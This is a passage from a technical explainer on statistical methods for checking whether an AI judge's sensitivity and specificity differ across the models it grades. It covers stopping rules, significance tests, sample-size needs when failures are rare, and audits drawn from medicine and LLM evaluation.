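*Application of the Adaptive Validation Substudy Design to Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* replays the method on 355 Danish patients. An algorithm flagged 70 of them as having a recurrence, and doctors' follow-up had found 63. Each time the algorithm flagged five new patients, the method checked those five and five random unflagged patients. For each rate, the method starts with a flat prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After x successes in n labels, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x), and its middle 95% is the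 credible interval.

Checking could stop when the lower limits for both PPV and negative predictive value (1 − FOR) exceeded 0.80 and both intervals were narrower than 0.15. It could also stop for futility if either upper limit fell below 0.80. The method stopped after 110 patients, or 120 with batches of 20, and saved about two thirds of the work.

The estimated PPV was 0.90 (interval 0.82 to 0.96) at 120 patients but 0.86 (0.75 to 0.93) over all 355, and the full-data result meets neither stopping criterion. By the paper's figures, about 55 of the first 60 flagged patients had a real recurrence, but only about five of the last ten did. The paper suggests that doctors may have lost track of some patients before recording a late recurrence. It also acknowledges that knowing the complete data influenced the choice of stopping point. AI evaluators can avoid problems with late cases by drawing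 each batch at random from the full run.

The width criterion also works poorly when failures are rare. On model A, getting the PPV interval narrower than 0.15 takes about 170 labels of flagged outputs, and equal batches add 170 labels of unflagged ones. About 70% of the time, those unflagged outputs will include no failures that the judge missed. The interval for FOR would then run up to 2.1%, well under the 0.15 width limit, but 2.1% of all A's unflagged outputs would be 205 missed failures, so the judge's sensitivity could be as low as 47%.

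A better criterion is the precision of the quantity the evaluator will report. In *Sampling Validation Data to Achieve a Planned Precision of the Bias-Adjusted Estimate*, Collin, MacLehose and colleagues (2022) continue checking until the corrected comparison reaches a precision chosen beforehand.

### Why stopping on a good result biases the test

Suppose a developer compares models A and B, which both fail 2% of the time, by running a 5% significance test after each batch of labels and stopping as soon as the difference is significant. Each additional test raises the probability of a false finding, which is about 14% with five equally spaced tests and about 19% with ten. With no limit on the number of tests, a false finding is eventually certain.

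Early stopping also exaggerates the estimated difference. With 500 labels per model and a 30/70 split, the standard error is 0.56 points. After a fifth of those labels, it is about 1.25 points, so an estimated difference must be at least 2.45 points to be significant, which is more than either model's failure rate.

Stopping labelling once the interval is narrow enough is safer in principle, because this criterion favours neither model. But if the experts find no misses, the usual interval for the false omission rate has zero width, so labelling will stop immediately.

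Even a cautious rule can bias the estimates. Suppose the evaluator labels 300 unflagged outputs, stops if none is a failure, and otherwise labels 300 more and averages over all 600. The estimated number of missed failures then averages 14.6 instead of 20 for A (27% too low) and 77 instead of 80 for B (4% too low). The rule would make the judge's errors on the two models look more unequal than they are.

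### Stopping rules that are safe

The simplest safe rule is to fix the total number of labels, use the pilot only to allocate them, and test once at the end. The two-wave designs above follow this rule as long as the evaluator doesn't decide after the pilot whether the study is worth finishing.

If the evaluator needs a good estimate of the share of unflagged outputs that are misses, the experts can keep labelling unflagged outputs until they have found a fixed number k of misses. If they label n outputs in total, k/n is slightly too high on average, but (k − 1)/(n − 1) is unbiased. For k = 5, the experts would label an average of about 2,400 unflagged outputs for A and about 600 for B.

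Clinical trials often test their data at several looks before the trial ends, but require stronger evidence at each one. With two equally spaced looks, the difference must reach 2.18 standard errors instead of 1.96, and with five it must reach 2.41. Keeping 80% power raises the planned maximum number of labels by about 11% for two looks and 23% for five, although many studies will stop before reaching it. These thresholds assume that the estimates are roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful when the experts have found only one or two misses.

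Anytime-valid tests let the evaluator check the result after every label. To show that fewer than 1% of A's unflagged outputs are failures, the evaluator starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 0.998/0.99 for each unflagged output that experts clear and by 0.2 for each failure they find. Each factor is the probability of that result at a failure rate of 0.2% divided by its probability at 1%. If the true rate is 1% or more, the score does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can stop as soon as the score reaches 20 and reject a failure rate of 1% or more at the 5% level.

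With no failures, the score reaches 20 after 373 labels, compared with about 300 for a fixed-size sample. Each failure adds about 200 labels. At A's true rate of 0.21%, the test takes about 640 labels on average. B's rate of 0.83% is also below the limit, but its score tends to shrink, so the evaluator should set a maximum number of labels in advance. A score that hasn't reached 20 by then doesn't show that B's rate is above 1%.

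## Which tests ask whether sensitivity and specificity are equal across models?

Correcting K models with one calibration assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and the same specificity on all of them. These are two separate null hypotheses:

- equal sensitivity: Se_1 = Se_2 = … = Se_K, where Se_k is the probability that the judge flags an output, given that model k wrote it and it is a true failure
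- equal specificity: Sp_1 = Sp_2 = … = Sp_K, where Sp_k is the probability that the judge leaves an output unflagged, given that model k wrote it and it is not a failure

Rejecting either equal sensitivity or equal specificity means that the judge's error is differential across models. Equal sensitivity concerns only true failures and equal specificity only non-failures, so neither hypothesis involves the models' failure rates.

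### Equal accuracy, F1 or PPV is a different hypothesis

PPV depends on a model's failure rate, and so do overall accuracy and F1, the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity. Model A fails 2% of the time and model C fails 1% of the time, and the judge makes errors at the same rates on both.

| | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 98% | 98% |
| PPV | 48% | 31% |
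| F1 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Accuracy | 97.8% | 97.9% |

With enough labels, a test of equal PPV or equal F1 would reject, even though one calibration would correct both models perfectly. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* (Silveira, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example from medicine. An HIV test with 99.7% sensitivity and 98.5% specificity has a PPV of about 14% when 0.24% of the population is infected and 95% when 23.1% is.

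Equal accuracy can also hide a serious difference in the judge's errors. Suppose the judge misses 20 failures and raises 196 false alarms on model A, but misses 80 of model B's 200 failures and raises 136 false alarms. The 60 extra misses on B offset the 60 fewer false alarms, so accuracy is 97.84% on both models. Correcting B's flag rate with A's error rates would then give an estimated failure rate of 0.6%, when the true rate is 2%.

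### Tests for a random validation sample

If experts labelled randomly chosen outputs, the test of equal sensitivity uses only the outputs they called failures. Suppose they labelled about 2,000 outputs from A, 2,000 from B and 4,000 from C and found 40 failures from each model, and that the judge flagged these failures at its true sensitivity for each model.

| True failures | Model A | Model B | Model C | Total |
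|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 36 | 24 | 36 | 96 |
| Missed | 4 | 16 | 4 | 24 |
| Total | 40 | 40 | 40 | 120 |

Pearson's chi-square test compares these counts with the counts expected under equal sensitivity. The judge flagged 96 of the 120 failures, or 80%, so the expected counts are 32 flagged and 8 missed for each model. For every cell, the evaluator squares the difference between the observed and expected count and divides by the expected count:

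- Model A: 4²/32 + 4²/8 = 2.5
- Model B: 8²/32 + 8²/8 = 10
- Model C: 4²/32 + 4²/8 = 2.5

The statistic is the sum, 15. If sensitivity is equal across models, it approximately follows a chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, here 2. The probability of a value of 15 or more is then about 0.0006. The test of equal specificity uses the same arithmetic on the non-failures. Because the two tests use different outputs, an evaluator can combine them into one joint test by adding the statistics and their degrees of freedom.

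The likelihood-ratio test uses the same table and the statistic 2 × Σ observed × ln(observed/expected), which is 14.2 here (p = 0.0008). Both tests rely on a large-sample approximation, and the usual rule is to trust it only when every expected count is at least 5. If the judge misses 20% of failures overall, meeting this rule takes 25 true failures per model, or about 1,250 random labels on A. For specificity, 250 non-failures per model are enough if the judge wrongly flags 2% of them.

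Fisher's exact test has no minimum sample size. Suppose experts label 500 random outputs from A and 500 from B and find 10 failures in each sample. The judge flagged 9 of A's failures and 6 of B's, so it missed 5 of the 20. Those 5 misses could fall among the 20 failures in 15,504 ways, and 2,352 of these (15%) put at most one miss on A. Adding the splits that put at most one miss on B gives p = 0.30.

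Fisher's test treats the total number of misses as fixed. This leaves only a few possible p-values, so when the null is true, the test rejects less than 5% of the time. Boschloo's test fixes only the number of failures per model. It ranks the possible tables by their Fisher p-value, calculates the probability of a table at least as extreme as the observed one for every possible shared sensitivity, and reports the largest. For the same counts it gives p = 0.15. Like Fisher's test, it is valid at any sample size, and it is never less powerful, but standard versions compare only two models, while Fisher's test extends to more.

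The chi-square test gives p = 0.12, but the expected number of misses is 2.5 per model, too few for the approximation to be reliable. None of these tests rejects equal sensitivity at the 5% level, despite a 30-point gap, because there are so few failures.

### Why McNemar's test does not fit

McNemar's test compares paired yes/no results by counting the pairs that disagree. It suits two judges reading the same outputs, because each failure gives a result for both. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), sixty versions of a judge mark the same 600 answers. The paper tests whether a change in design changes the verdicts using Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test to more than two sets of results.

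When one judge grades two models, the models' failures are different outputs, even if both models answer the same prompts. If A and B each fail on 200 of the same 10,000 prompts and their failures are unrelated, they will both fail on about four. McNemar's test of sensitivity could use only those four prompts. If both models failed on 100 of the same prompts, the test would have more data, but it would compare sensitivity only on those prompts, where failures may be easier or harder to spot than usual.

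McNemar's test on the verdicts for all 10,000 prompts avoids this shortage, but it tests whether the flag rates are equal. Flag rates can differ because the models' failure rates differ, even when the judge errs equally on both models.

### Samples drawn by verdict

If the evaluator sampled flagged and unflagged outputs separately, the test has to use the weighted estimates. For each model k, let L_k be the estimated log-odds of sensitivity and V_k its variance, both from the weighting formulas given earlier. A Wald test divides an estimated difference by its standard error, so for two models

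z = (L_A − L_B) / √(V_A + V_B)

and the test rejects equal sensitivity at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. For K models, the statistic is the sum of (L_k − L̄)²/V_k, where L̄ is the average of the L_k weighted by 1/V_k. It has K − 1 degrees of freedom. The test of equal specificity uses the log-odds and variance for specificity in the same way. If the judged outputs are a sample from a larger stream, each variance also needs the term for sampling error in the flag rate.

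Suppose experts label 200 flagged and 2,400 unflagged outputs from each model. They confirm 96 failures among the flagged outputs for A and 76 for B. Among the unflagged outputs, they find 5 failures the judge missed for A and 20 for B. The log-odds of sensitivity are 2.20 for A and 0.40 for B, which are sensitivities of 90% and 60%. The variances of the log-odds are 0.205 and 0.058, so z = 1.80/0.51 = 3.5 and p is below 0.001. The same test for specificity gives z = 0.02.

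This test took 5,200 labels. With 150 flagged and 350 unflagged labels per model, a likely result is no misses for model A and three for model B. Model A's estimated log-odds are then infinite, so the Wald test is undefined.

An evaluator can instead test how the misses divide between the models. If sensitivity is equal, a model with more caught failures should also have more missed ones, so the expected number of misses in each unflagged sample is proportional to n0·p·PPV/(1 − p), where n0 is the number of labels in that sample. With PPVs of 48% and 38%, about 60% of the misses should come from A, and the probability that all three come from B is 0.4³, or about 6%. This treats the PPVs as known, which is reasonable because PPV is estimated much more precisely from 150 flagged labels than FOR is from three misses.

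Running Fisher's test on the raw counts can produce a false difference. Let model D fail 10% of the time, and let the judge have the same sensitivity and specificity on D as on A. Experts label 100 flagged and 100 unflagged outputs from each model, with typical results:

| Non-failures in the sample | Model A | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 52 | 17 |
| Unflagged | 100 | 99 |
| Specificity from raw counts | 66% | 85% |
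| True specificity | 98% | 98% |

Fisher's test gives a p-value below 0.001, even though the specificities are equal. Model A has more false alarms in the sample because it fails less often, so a larger share of the judge's flags on it are wrong. The weighted test gives z = 0.1.

Raw counts can also hide a real difference, as they did earlier for A and B. Typical counts from that design are 48 caught failures and no misses for A, and 38 caught failures and one miss for B. Fisher's test of equal sensitivity on these counts gives p = 0.45. Fisher's test is a valid test of equal PPV on the flagged labels alone and of equal FOR on the unflagged labels alone, but shared calibration needs equal sensitivity and specificity.

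### One regression for all the models

Logistic regression can test both hypotheses at once. The outcome is the judge's verdict, and the predictors are the expert label, the model and their interaction:

log-odds of a flag = a + b·F + g_k + d_k·F

F is 1 for a true failure and 0 otherwise. Model A is the baseline, so its g and d are zero. For any other model, g_k is the difference from A in the log-odds of a false alarm, and g_k + d_k is the difference in the log-odds of catching a failure. The hypotheses become:

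- equal specificity: every g_k is zero
- equal sensitivity: every g_k + d_k is zero
- both: every g_k and every d_k is zero

A common mistake is to test only the interaction, d_k. It is zero when switching models shifts the log-odds of a flag by the same amount for failures and non-failures, which can happen even when both error rates differ widely between models. Elie and Coste (2008) fit this kind of regression to cervical smear tests from 1,781 women in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*. In one reading of the smears, sensitivity was 92% for women with a positive test for human papillomavirus (HPV) and 64% for the others, and specificity was 76% and 93%, respectively. The p-value was 0.18 for the interaction and below 0.001 for the main effect of HPV status. Elie and Coste warn that the interaction test lacks power.

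Leaving out the interaction is also a mistake. The judge's odds of flagging a failure are six times as high for A as for B, but its odds of flagging a non-failure are the same for both models. A regression without the interaction, fitted to all 20,000 outputs, would combine these two odds ratios into one of about 1.3, because 98% of the outputs are non-failures.

The regression can include other predictors, such as an output's length or topic. In Elie and Coste's data, smoking, European origin and education seemed to affect the smear test's accuracy until the regression included HPV status, age and the type of clinic. Such predictors can help explain why the judge errs more on one model, but the decision to share a calibration shouldn't depend on them. If the judge misses more of B's failures only because B writes longer answers, correcting B with A's error rates is still wrong.

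The regression also needs a representative sample. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* uses logistic regression to estimate the accuracy of diagnosis codes, assuming the validated patients are exchangeable with the whole cohort. If the evaluator sampled by the judge's verdict, the regression needs the sampling weights, and the standard errors must account for them.

#### Several outputs per prompt

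All these tests treat the labelled outputs as independent. The outputs aren't independent if the sample contains several answers to one prompt, because a judge that misunderstands the prompt may misjudge them all. Suppose each model's 40 failures in the chi-square example were five answers to each of eight prompts, with different prompts for each model. If the correlation between verdicts on answers to the same prompt were 0.2, the variance would be 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8 times as large. The chi-square statistic would fall from 15 to 8.3, and the p-value would rise from 0.0006 to 0.016.

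Cluster-robust standard errors allow for this in the regression, but they need at least a few dozen prompts with failures to be reliable. The evaluator can instead use the bootstrap, recalculating the difference on many samples of prompts drawn with replacement and including all outputs from every model for each drawn prompt. Fiedler resamples paired questions in this way when comparing models. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting a judge's false-accept rate (the share of failures it misses) and false-reject rate (the share of non-failures it flags), with intervals clustered on the question.

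#### Many models

Ten models make 45 pairs, and testing both hypotheses on each pair takes 90 tests. If the judge erred equally on all ten models, 4.5 of those tests would reject on average at the 5% level. One overall test of each hypothesis across the ten models avoids most of this problem, but it doesn't identify which model differs.

If the evaluator needs to know which pairs of models differ, Holm's method limits the chance of even one false rejection. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, rejecting hypotheses until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of rejections that are false. It finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05·i/m, and rejects the hypotheses with the i smallest p-values. With p-values of 0.002, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.20, Holm's method rejects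 two hypotheses and Benjamini–Hochberg rejects three. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* uses Benjamini–Hochberg within each level of item difficulty.

These corrections make it less likely that a test finds a difference that doesn't exist, but more likely that it misses a real one. Missing a real difference is the worse mistake when the aim is to justify a shared calibration.

### Testing without expert labels

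*Testing the Assumption of Non-differential Misclassification in Case-Control Studies* (Lee and Hui, 2013) proposes a test that needs no validation data. A case-control study compares people who have a condition (cases) with people who don't (controls) to see whether some exposure was more common among the cases. The exposure records contain errors, and the test is meant to show whether the error rates are the same in both groups. In an AI evaluation, the two groups would be two models and the recorded exposure would be the judge's flag.

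Lee and Hui start from the observed counts and list the tables that could be the true ones, moving one person at a time between "exposed" and "unexposed". Each candidate table gives a sensitivity and a specificity for cases and for controls. They keep the pairs compatible with the observed rates and calculate Youden's J for each, giving one list of J values for cases and another for controls.

Two standard tests compare the lists of J values. The Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test estimates the probability that a J value from one list exceeds one from the other, then divides the estimate's difference from one half by its standard error to get z. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of J and rejects the hypothesis that they are equal if the gap exceeds a critical value.

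| Study | Exposed cases | Exposed controls | z | Largest gap | Critical value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landslide deaths and not seeing warning signs | 37 of 39 | 27 of 52 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Endometrial cancer and oestrogen use | 55 of 183 | 19 of 183 | −1.44 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Sudden infant death and antibiotics in pregnancy | 122 of 564 | 101 of 580 | 1.52 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

Neither test rejected equal error rates in any of the three studies. Differential error seems plausible in the landslide study, because the researchers had to ask survivors what the dead had seen.

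These results are weak evidence because the observed counts don't show which outputs were misclassified. The flag counts for A and B fit a judge that errs equally on both models if B fails 1.3% of the time, and a judge with lower sensitivity on B if B fails 2% of the time, so no calculation on the flag counts alone can distinguish these cases. The candidate tables also aren't a random sample, so the usual critical values have no clear meaning.

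The method also calculates sensitivity and specificity in an unusual way. In the landslide study, one candidate moves a single dead person from "unexposed" to "exposed". The usual definitions give a sensitivity of 37/38 (97%) and a specificity of 100%, but Lee and Hui's formula, which divides by the sum of the true and observed counts, gives 99% and 67%.

The paper's claim that no test of the assumption existed is too broad. The paper builds partly on Hui's thesis, *Testing an Assumption of Non-Differential Misclassification in Case-Control Studies*, whose abstract limits the claim to studies without validation data. Expert labels are validation data, so the chi-square test above can test the assumption.

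*Fisher's Exact Test for Misclassified Data* (Lee, 2011) shows that the p-value of Fisher's test on error-prone counts doesn't depend on sensitivity or specificity, although its power does. In an example with 28 pairs of twins, the expected power is 0.45 with perfect classification and between 0.23 and 0.40 under six possible sets of error rates. Applied to an AI judge's flag counts for two models, the test would check whether the flag rates are equal. It tests whether the failure rates are equal only if the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both models, which is the assumption in question.

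### Testing the difference in Youden's J

ΔJ, the diagnostic that Fiedler proposes, is the difference between the judge's J on two models. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient statistical tests to compare Youden index*, developed tests for comparing J values, and Silveira and colleagues provide software for them. These tests compare two diagnostic tests, but the arithmetic for two independent groups also works for one judge on two models. With m1 labelled failures and m0 labelled non-failures in a random sample,

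variance of J = Se(1 − Se)/m1 + Sp(1 − Sp)/m0

and z is the difference between the two J values divided by the square root of the summed variances.

Equal J is a weaker condition than equal sensitivity and specificity. If the judge's sensitivity is higher on B than on A and its specificity is lower by the same amount, ΔJ is zero. Rearranging the error formula for shared calibration shows the consequence. With ΔJ and ΔSp as the values on B minus those on A,

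error for B = (θ·ΔJ − ΔSp) / J_A

When ΔJ is zero, the error is −ΔSp/J_A at any failure rate. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 on A, and 0.91 and 0.97 on B, so J is 0.88 on both. If B's true failure rate is 2%, shared calibration estimates it at 3.1%. Silveira and colleagues describe two diagnostic tests with a J of 0.78, one with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.80, the other with the values reversed. If a judge performed like the second test on A and the first on B, shared calibration would estimate B's failure rate at 25% instead of 2%.

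Such offsetting changes are likely in practice. A judge that flags one model's outputs more readily, perhaps because of their tone, will catch more of that model's failures but also raise more false alarms.

The test of ΔJ can also miss a harmful gap when J does differ. If two models each fail 2% of the time, 2,000 random labels per model include about 40 failures and 1,960 non-failures. If sensitivity is 0.90 on both models and specificity is 0.98 on one and 0.97 on the other, the specificity test gives z = 2.0 on average, but the ΔJ test gives 0.15. With so few failures, the sensitivity estimates are noisy enough to hide the specificity gap in J. When Mistral Large judged Fiedler's engineering questions, the 95% interval for the gap in the share of wrong answers it caught excluded zero, but the interval for ΔJ included it. That share is sensitivity here, but Fiedler's tables list it as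 specificity because "positive" there means a correct answer.

A better single test weights the two gaps as the error formula does:

z = [θ·ΔSe − (1 − θ)·ΔSp] / √[θ²·var(ΔSe) + (1 − θ)²·var(ΔSp)]

Here θ is B's failure rate, estimated from its own expert labels. For the same one-point specificity gap, the test gives z = 1.9. When failures are rare, a sensitivity gap has little effect on the result, just as it has little effect on the shared correction. The test therefore measures whether sharing the calibration would distort B's failure rate, and it can miss differential error when the sensitivity and specificity gaps cancel.

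## Why do the tests miss large differences when failures are rare?

A test of equal sensitivity uses only true failures, and a sample from a model that fails 2% of the time contains very few. With 500 random labels on each of models A and B, Fisher's exact test detects a difference between sensitivities of 0.90 and 0.60 only about 15% of the time. Specificity is much easier to test because the judge's false alarms are all among the small group of outputs it flagged.

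### Ten failures per model

Five hundred random labels contain about ten failures from each model. If the judge caught all ten of A's, Fisher's test rejects equal sensitivity at the 5% level only when the judge missed at least five of B's. If the judge missed one of A's, the test rejects only when the judge missed at least seven of B's.

Those results are unlikely even though the gap is real. The judge catches all ten of A's failures 35% of the time and misses five or more of B's failures 37% of the time, so both happen in about 13% of studies. The other combinations that lead to rejection raise the power to 15%. Boschloo's test also rejects when the judge misses none of A's failures and four of B's, which raises the power to about 29%, but it would still miss the gap in about seven studies out of ten.

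With still fewer failures, no result can be significant. Suppose 150 random labels per model include three failures from each, and the judge catches all three of A's and none of B's. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.10, even though this is the largest possible difference. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the same limit for tests of whether a classifier treats groups of people equally. Its method calculates, for each group size, how extreme a group's outcomes must be before a test can reject equal treatment. A group of only a few people may never provide conclusive evidence.

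### How many failures a test needs

The usual sample-size formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of failures needed per model for 80% power:

m = [1.96·√(2S(1 − S)) + 0.84·√(Se_A(1 − Se_A) + Se_B(1 − Se_B))]² / (Se_A − Se_B)²

Here S is the average of the two sensitivities. For 0.90 and 0.60 the formula gives 32 failures per model, which is right for the chi-square test. Fisher's test is more cautious and needs about 38. At a 2% failure rate, finding that many takes 1,600 to 1,900 random labels per model. The numbers rise quickly as the gap narrows:

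| Sensitivity on A | Sensitivity on the other model | Failures needed per model | Random labels per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 20 to 25 | 1,000 to 1,250 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 32 to 38 | 1,600 to 1,900 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 62 to 72 | 3,100 to 3,600 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 199 to 219 | 10,000 to 11,000 |

Detecting a ten-point gap would therefore take about 10,000 labels, as many as there are outputs in the whole run. If the models failed 1% of the time, every figure in the last column would double.

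The formula gives the number of failures needed, which is easy to mistake for the number of outputs. *Sensitivity, Specificity, Predictive Values, and Accuracy of Three Diagnostic Tests*, a study of tests that predict whether a dental anaesthetic will fail, uses the formula for sensitivities of 100% and 84%. It calculates a sample of 44 patients and includes 53, but only the patients whose anaesthetic failed count towards sensitivity. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* accounts for this in an example about detecting fractures. Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within five points takes 692 patients if 20% of them have a fracture, and about 6,900 if 2% do.

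*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives the variance of a sensitivity estimate, per labelled output, as Se(1 − Se)/θ, so a failure rate θ of 2% multiplies it by 50. The paper's sample size formula gives about 1,440 labels per model for A and B. This is a little below 1,600 because it uses each model's own variance, while the formula above partly uses a pooled one. As with failure rates, dividing the labels unequally between the models helps little, reducing the total by only about 5%.

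*Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of how reproducible fairness audits are, reports error rates only for groups with at least 30 positives and 30 negatives. One of its comparisons uses 43 hospital readmissions from 38 patients and 31 from 24 patients. Thirty failures per model would be a sensible minimum for reporting a sensitivity, but a test with that many needs a gap in sensitivity of about 31 percentage points to reach 80% power. Repeated cases from the same patient, or several answers to the same prompt, reduce the power further.

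Adding models doesn't solve the problem. If the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 on nine models and 0.60 on a tenth, one chi-square test across all ten needs roughly 22 failures per model. That is fewer per model than for a pair, but it takes about 11,000 labels in total under random sampling, and rejecting equal sensitivity doesn't identify which model differs. Finding that model by comparing all 45 pairs takes about 68 failures per model at the strictest threshold in Holm's method.

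### Why splitting by verdict barely helps with sensitivity

Comparing A's and C's failure rates took about 80% fewer labels when the labels were split between flagged and unflagged outputs. Testing for equal sensitivity takes 10% to 20% fewer with the same split.

The test depends mostly on how many of the judge's missed failures the experts find. Model A has 20 of these misses among its 10,000 outputs, or 0.200%. If the experts skip the outputs the judge flagged, the same 20 misses are among 9,624 outputs, or 0.208%. Each label is then only about 4% more likely to find a miss.

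The best split for estimating sensitivity puts about 5% of A's labels on flagged outputs, close to the 4% or so that a random sample puts there. With the best split for each model, the Wald test on the log-odds of sensitivity needs about 1,650 labels per model for 80% power, compared with 1,870 when outputs are sampled at random. Testing how the misses divide between the models, as described in the previous section, needs around 1,500. These figures are rough because the experts would find only about three of A's misses.

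The 30/70 split is good for estimating failure rates, but an evaluator who keeps it for the sensitivity test would need about 2,100 labels per model. That is more than with random sampling, because the extra flagged labels add almost nothing to this test.

#### When the experts find no misses

Finding no failures among 350 of A's unflagged outputs is still consistent with a judge sensitivity on A as low as 69%, as shown earlier. With 300 outputs, the lower limit is about 65%, close to the judge's true sensitivity on B, and with smaller samples it is lower still.

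| Unflagged outputs labelled | Lowest sensitivity on A if none is a failure | Chance of finding none, model A | Chance of finding none, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | 81% | 44% |
| 300 | 65% | 54% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 12% | below 0.1% |

The limits treat the judge's sensitivity, the share of failures it catches, as known, but a study has to estimate it. In the first row, the experts would find no misses for either model in about a third of studies. The judge's estimated sensitivity would then be 100% on both models, and no test could detect a difference.

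Webber's *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) analyses this problem for document searches in lawsuits. Recall, the share of relevant documents that a search retrieves, is the equivalent of sensitivity. In his example, a search retrieves 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, and reviewers check 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents. The true recall is 25%, but the estimates average 31%. In about one sample in twenty, the estimate is exactly 100% because the reviewers find no relevant documents among the unretrieved ones. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own search have a perverse incentive to check fewer documents, since a smaller sample is less likely to turn up a miss. A developer who audits a judge has the same incentive.

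The bias also shrinks the gap in estimated sensitivity between models. With 300 unflagged labels per model, the estimates would average 91% for A and 64% for B, compared with true values of 90% and 60%.

Webber recommends an interval that remains usable when no misses are found. It starts from a prior equivalent to having seen half a relevant and half an irrelevant document in each group. The method updates that prior with the labels and simulates the resulting range of recall. In his simulations, the interval's coverage was close to the intended level. For A, with no misses in 300, the interval would start at about 69%, so it too is wide.

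### Why specificity is easier to test

Suppose model E fails 2% of the time, as model A does, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 on both, but its specificity is 0.98 on A and 0.97 on E. This one-point gap distorted shared calibration in earlier examples. Detecting it with 80% power takes about 3,800 non-failures per model, or about 3,900 random labels.

All of the judge's false alarms are among the outputs it flagged, 376 for A and 474 for E. If experts label all 850, they will find about 196 false alarms for A and 294 for E. The difference is about 4.4 standard errors, and a test would detect a gap of this size more than 99% of the time.

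The experts have not checked the unflagged outputs, but missed failures barely affect specificity when failures are rare. A would need more than 3,000 missed failures for its false-alarm rate to rise from 2% to E's 3%.

False alarms make up 2% of A's outputs but 52% of its flagged outputs, so looking only at flagged outputs makes them about 27 times easier to find. Looking only at unflagged outputs makes misses just 4% easier to find. If missed failures are rare, about 90 labels on flagged outputs per model would be enough for 80% power.

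Labelling more flagged outputs can't remove the chance variation in the judge's own results. Even if experts label every flagged output, a test with 10,000 outputs per model has 80% power to detect a specificity gap of about 0.6 percentage points. A gap that size would shift the result of a shared correction by about 0.7 points, which is a third of the true failure rate. Detecting a 0.3-point gap would require about 37,000 judged outputs per model.

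### An audit with 48 outputs per group

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) shows how little a small audit can settle even when failures are common. It compares prompts rather than models, but the statistical problem is the same. Six language models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist. The prompts varied the pressure on the models, for example by asking them to reconsider an answer or insisting that a film was real. An answer counted as a failure if it made an unsupported claim about the invented thing. An automatic pipeline scored the answers with fixed rules and sent ambiguous cases to an AI judge.

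For the main check of error rates, Crayton sampled 48 answers in each of six prompt conditions, eight from each model. Mistral Large 3, another language model, supplied the reference labels. A third model agreed with it on 94 of the 96 answers that both labelled, but no human labelled any of the answers.

| Prompt condition | Failures the pipeline caught | False alarms among non-failures | False-positive rate (95% interval) |
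|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | 27 of 27 | 7 of 21 | 33.3% (17–55%) |
| Soft cue | 7 of 10 | 1 of 38 | 2.6% (0.5–14%) |
| Neutral | 23 of 23 | 1 of 25 | 4.0% (0.7–20%) |
| Existence | 15 of 16 | 3 of 32 | 9.4% (3–24%) |
| Confidence | 20 of 20 | 5 of 28 | 17.9% (8–36%) |
| Authority | 28 of 28 | 1 of 20 | 5.0% (0.9–24%) |

The pipeline's overall F1 was 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across the six conditions. Crayton's test did not reject equal false-positive rates (p = 0.105). The largest of the 15 pairwise gaps, between Spontaneous and Soft cue, had a p-value of 0.157 after Holm's correction.

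Besides sample size, the choice of test can decide the result when there are so few false alarms. A plain chi-square test on the counts in the table gives p of about 0.005, but the expected number of false alarms is below five in every condition, and the test doesn't account for some answers being about the same question. Crayton's test allows for repeated questions and for differences between the models.

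He also calculates how many non-failures a future audit would need per condition. Detecting a gap as large as the biggest one observed would take about 20, and detecting a gap between rates of around 20% and 30% would take 292. These figures treat the answers as independent and leave out the correction for multiple comparisons. With 15 pairs, Holm's strictest threshold would raise them to about 35 and 530. The 20 is probably also too low because the largest of 15 observed gaps tends to exaggerate the true one. The audit already had at least 20 non-failures in every condition and didn't confirm the gap.

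Crayton then corrected the comparison between the Confidence and Neutral prompts using separate error rates for each prompt. On 300 matched pairs of model and question, the difference in failure rates was 11.3 percentage points according to the pipeline and 7.0 according to Mistral's labels. The corrected estimate was 3.2 points, with a 95% interval from −14.6 to +19.7. The correction used error rates from 48 answers per prompt, too few to show even which prompt produced more failures.

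Labelling the matched answers directly worked better. For another pair of prompts, the pipeline reported a difference of 9.3 points and Mistral's labels gave 2.3, an overstatement of 7.0 points (interval 1.3 to 12.8). This check detected the distortion without estimating sensitivity or specificity. About 43% of the answers in the smaller audit were failures, which helped. If only 2% were, 300 answers per prompt would contain about six failures, and 48 would contain about one.

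### Finding more failures

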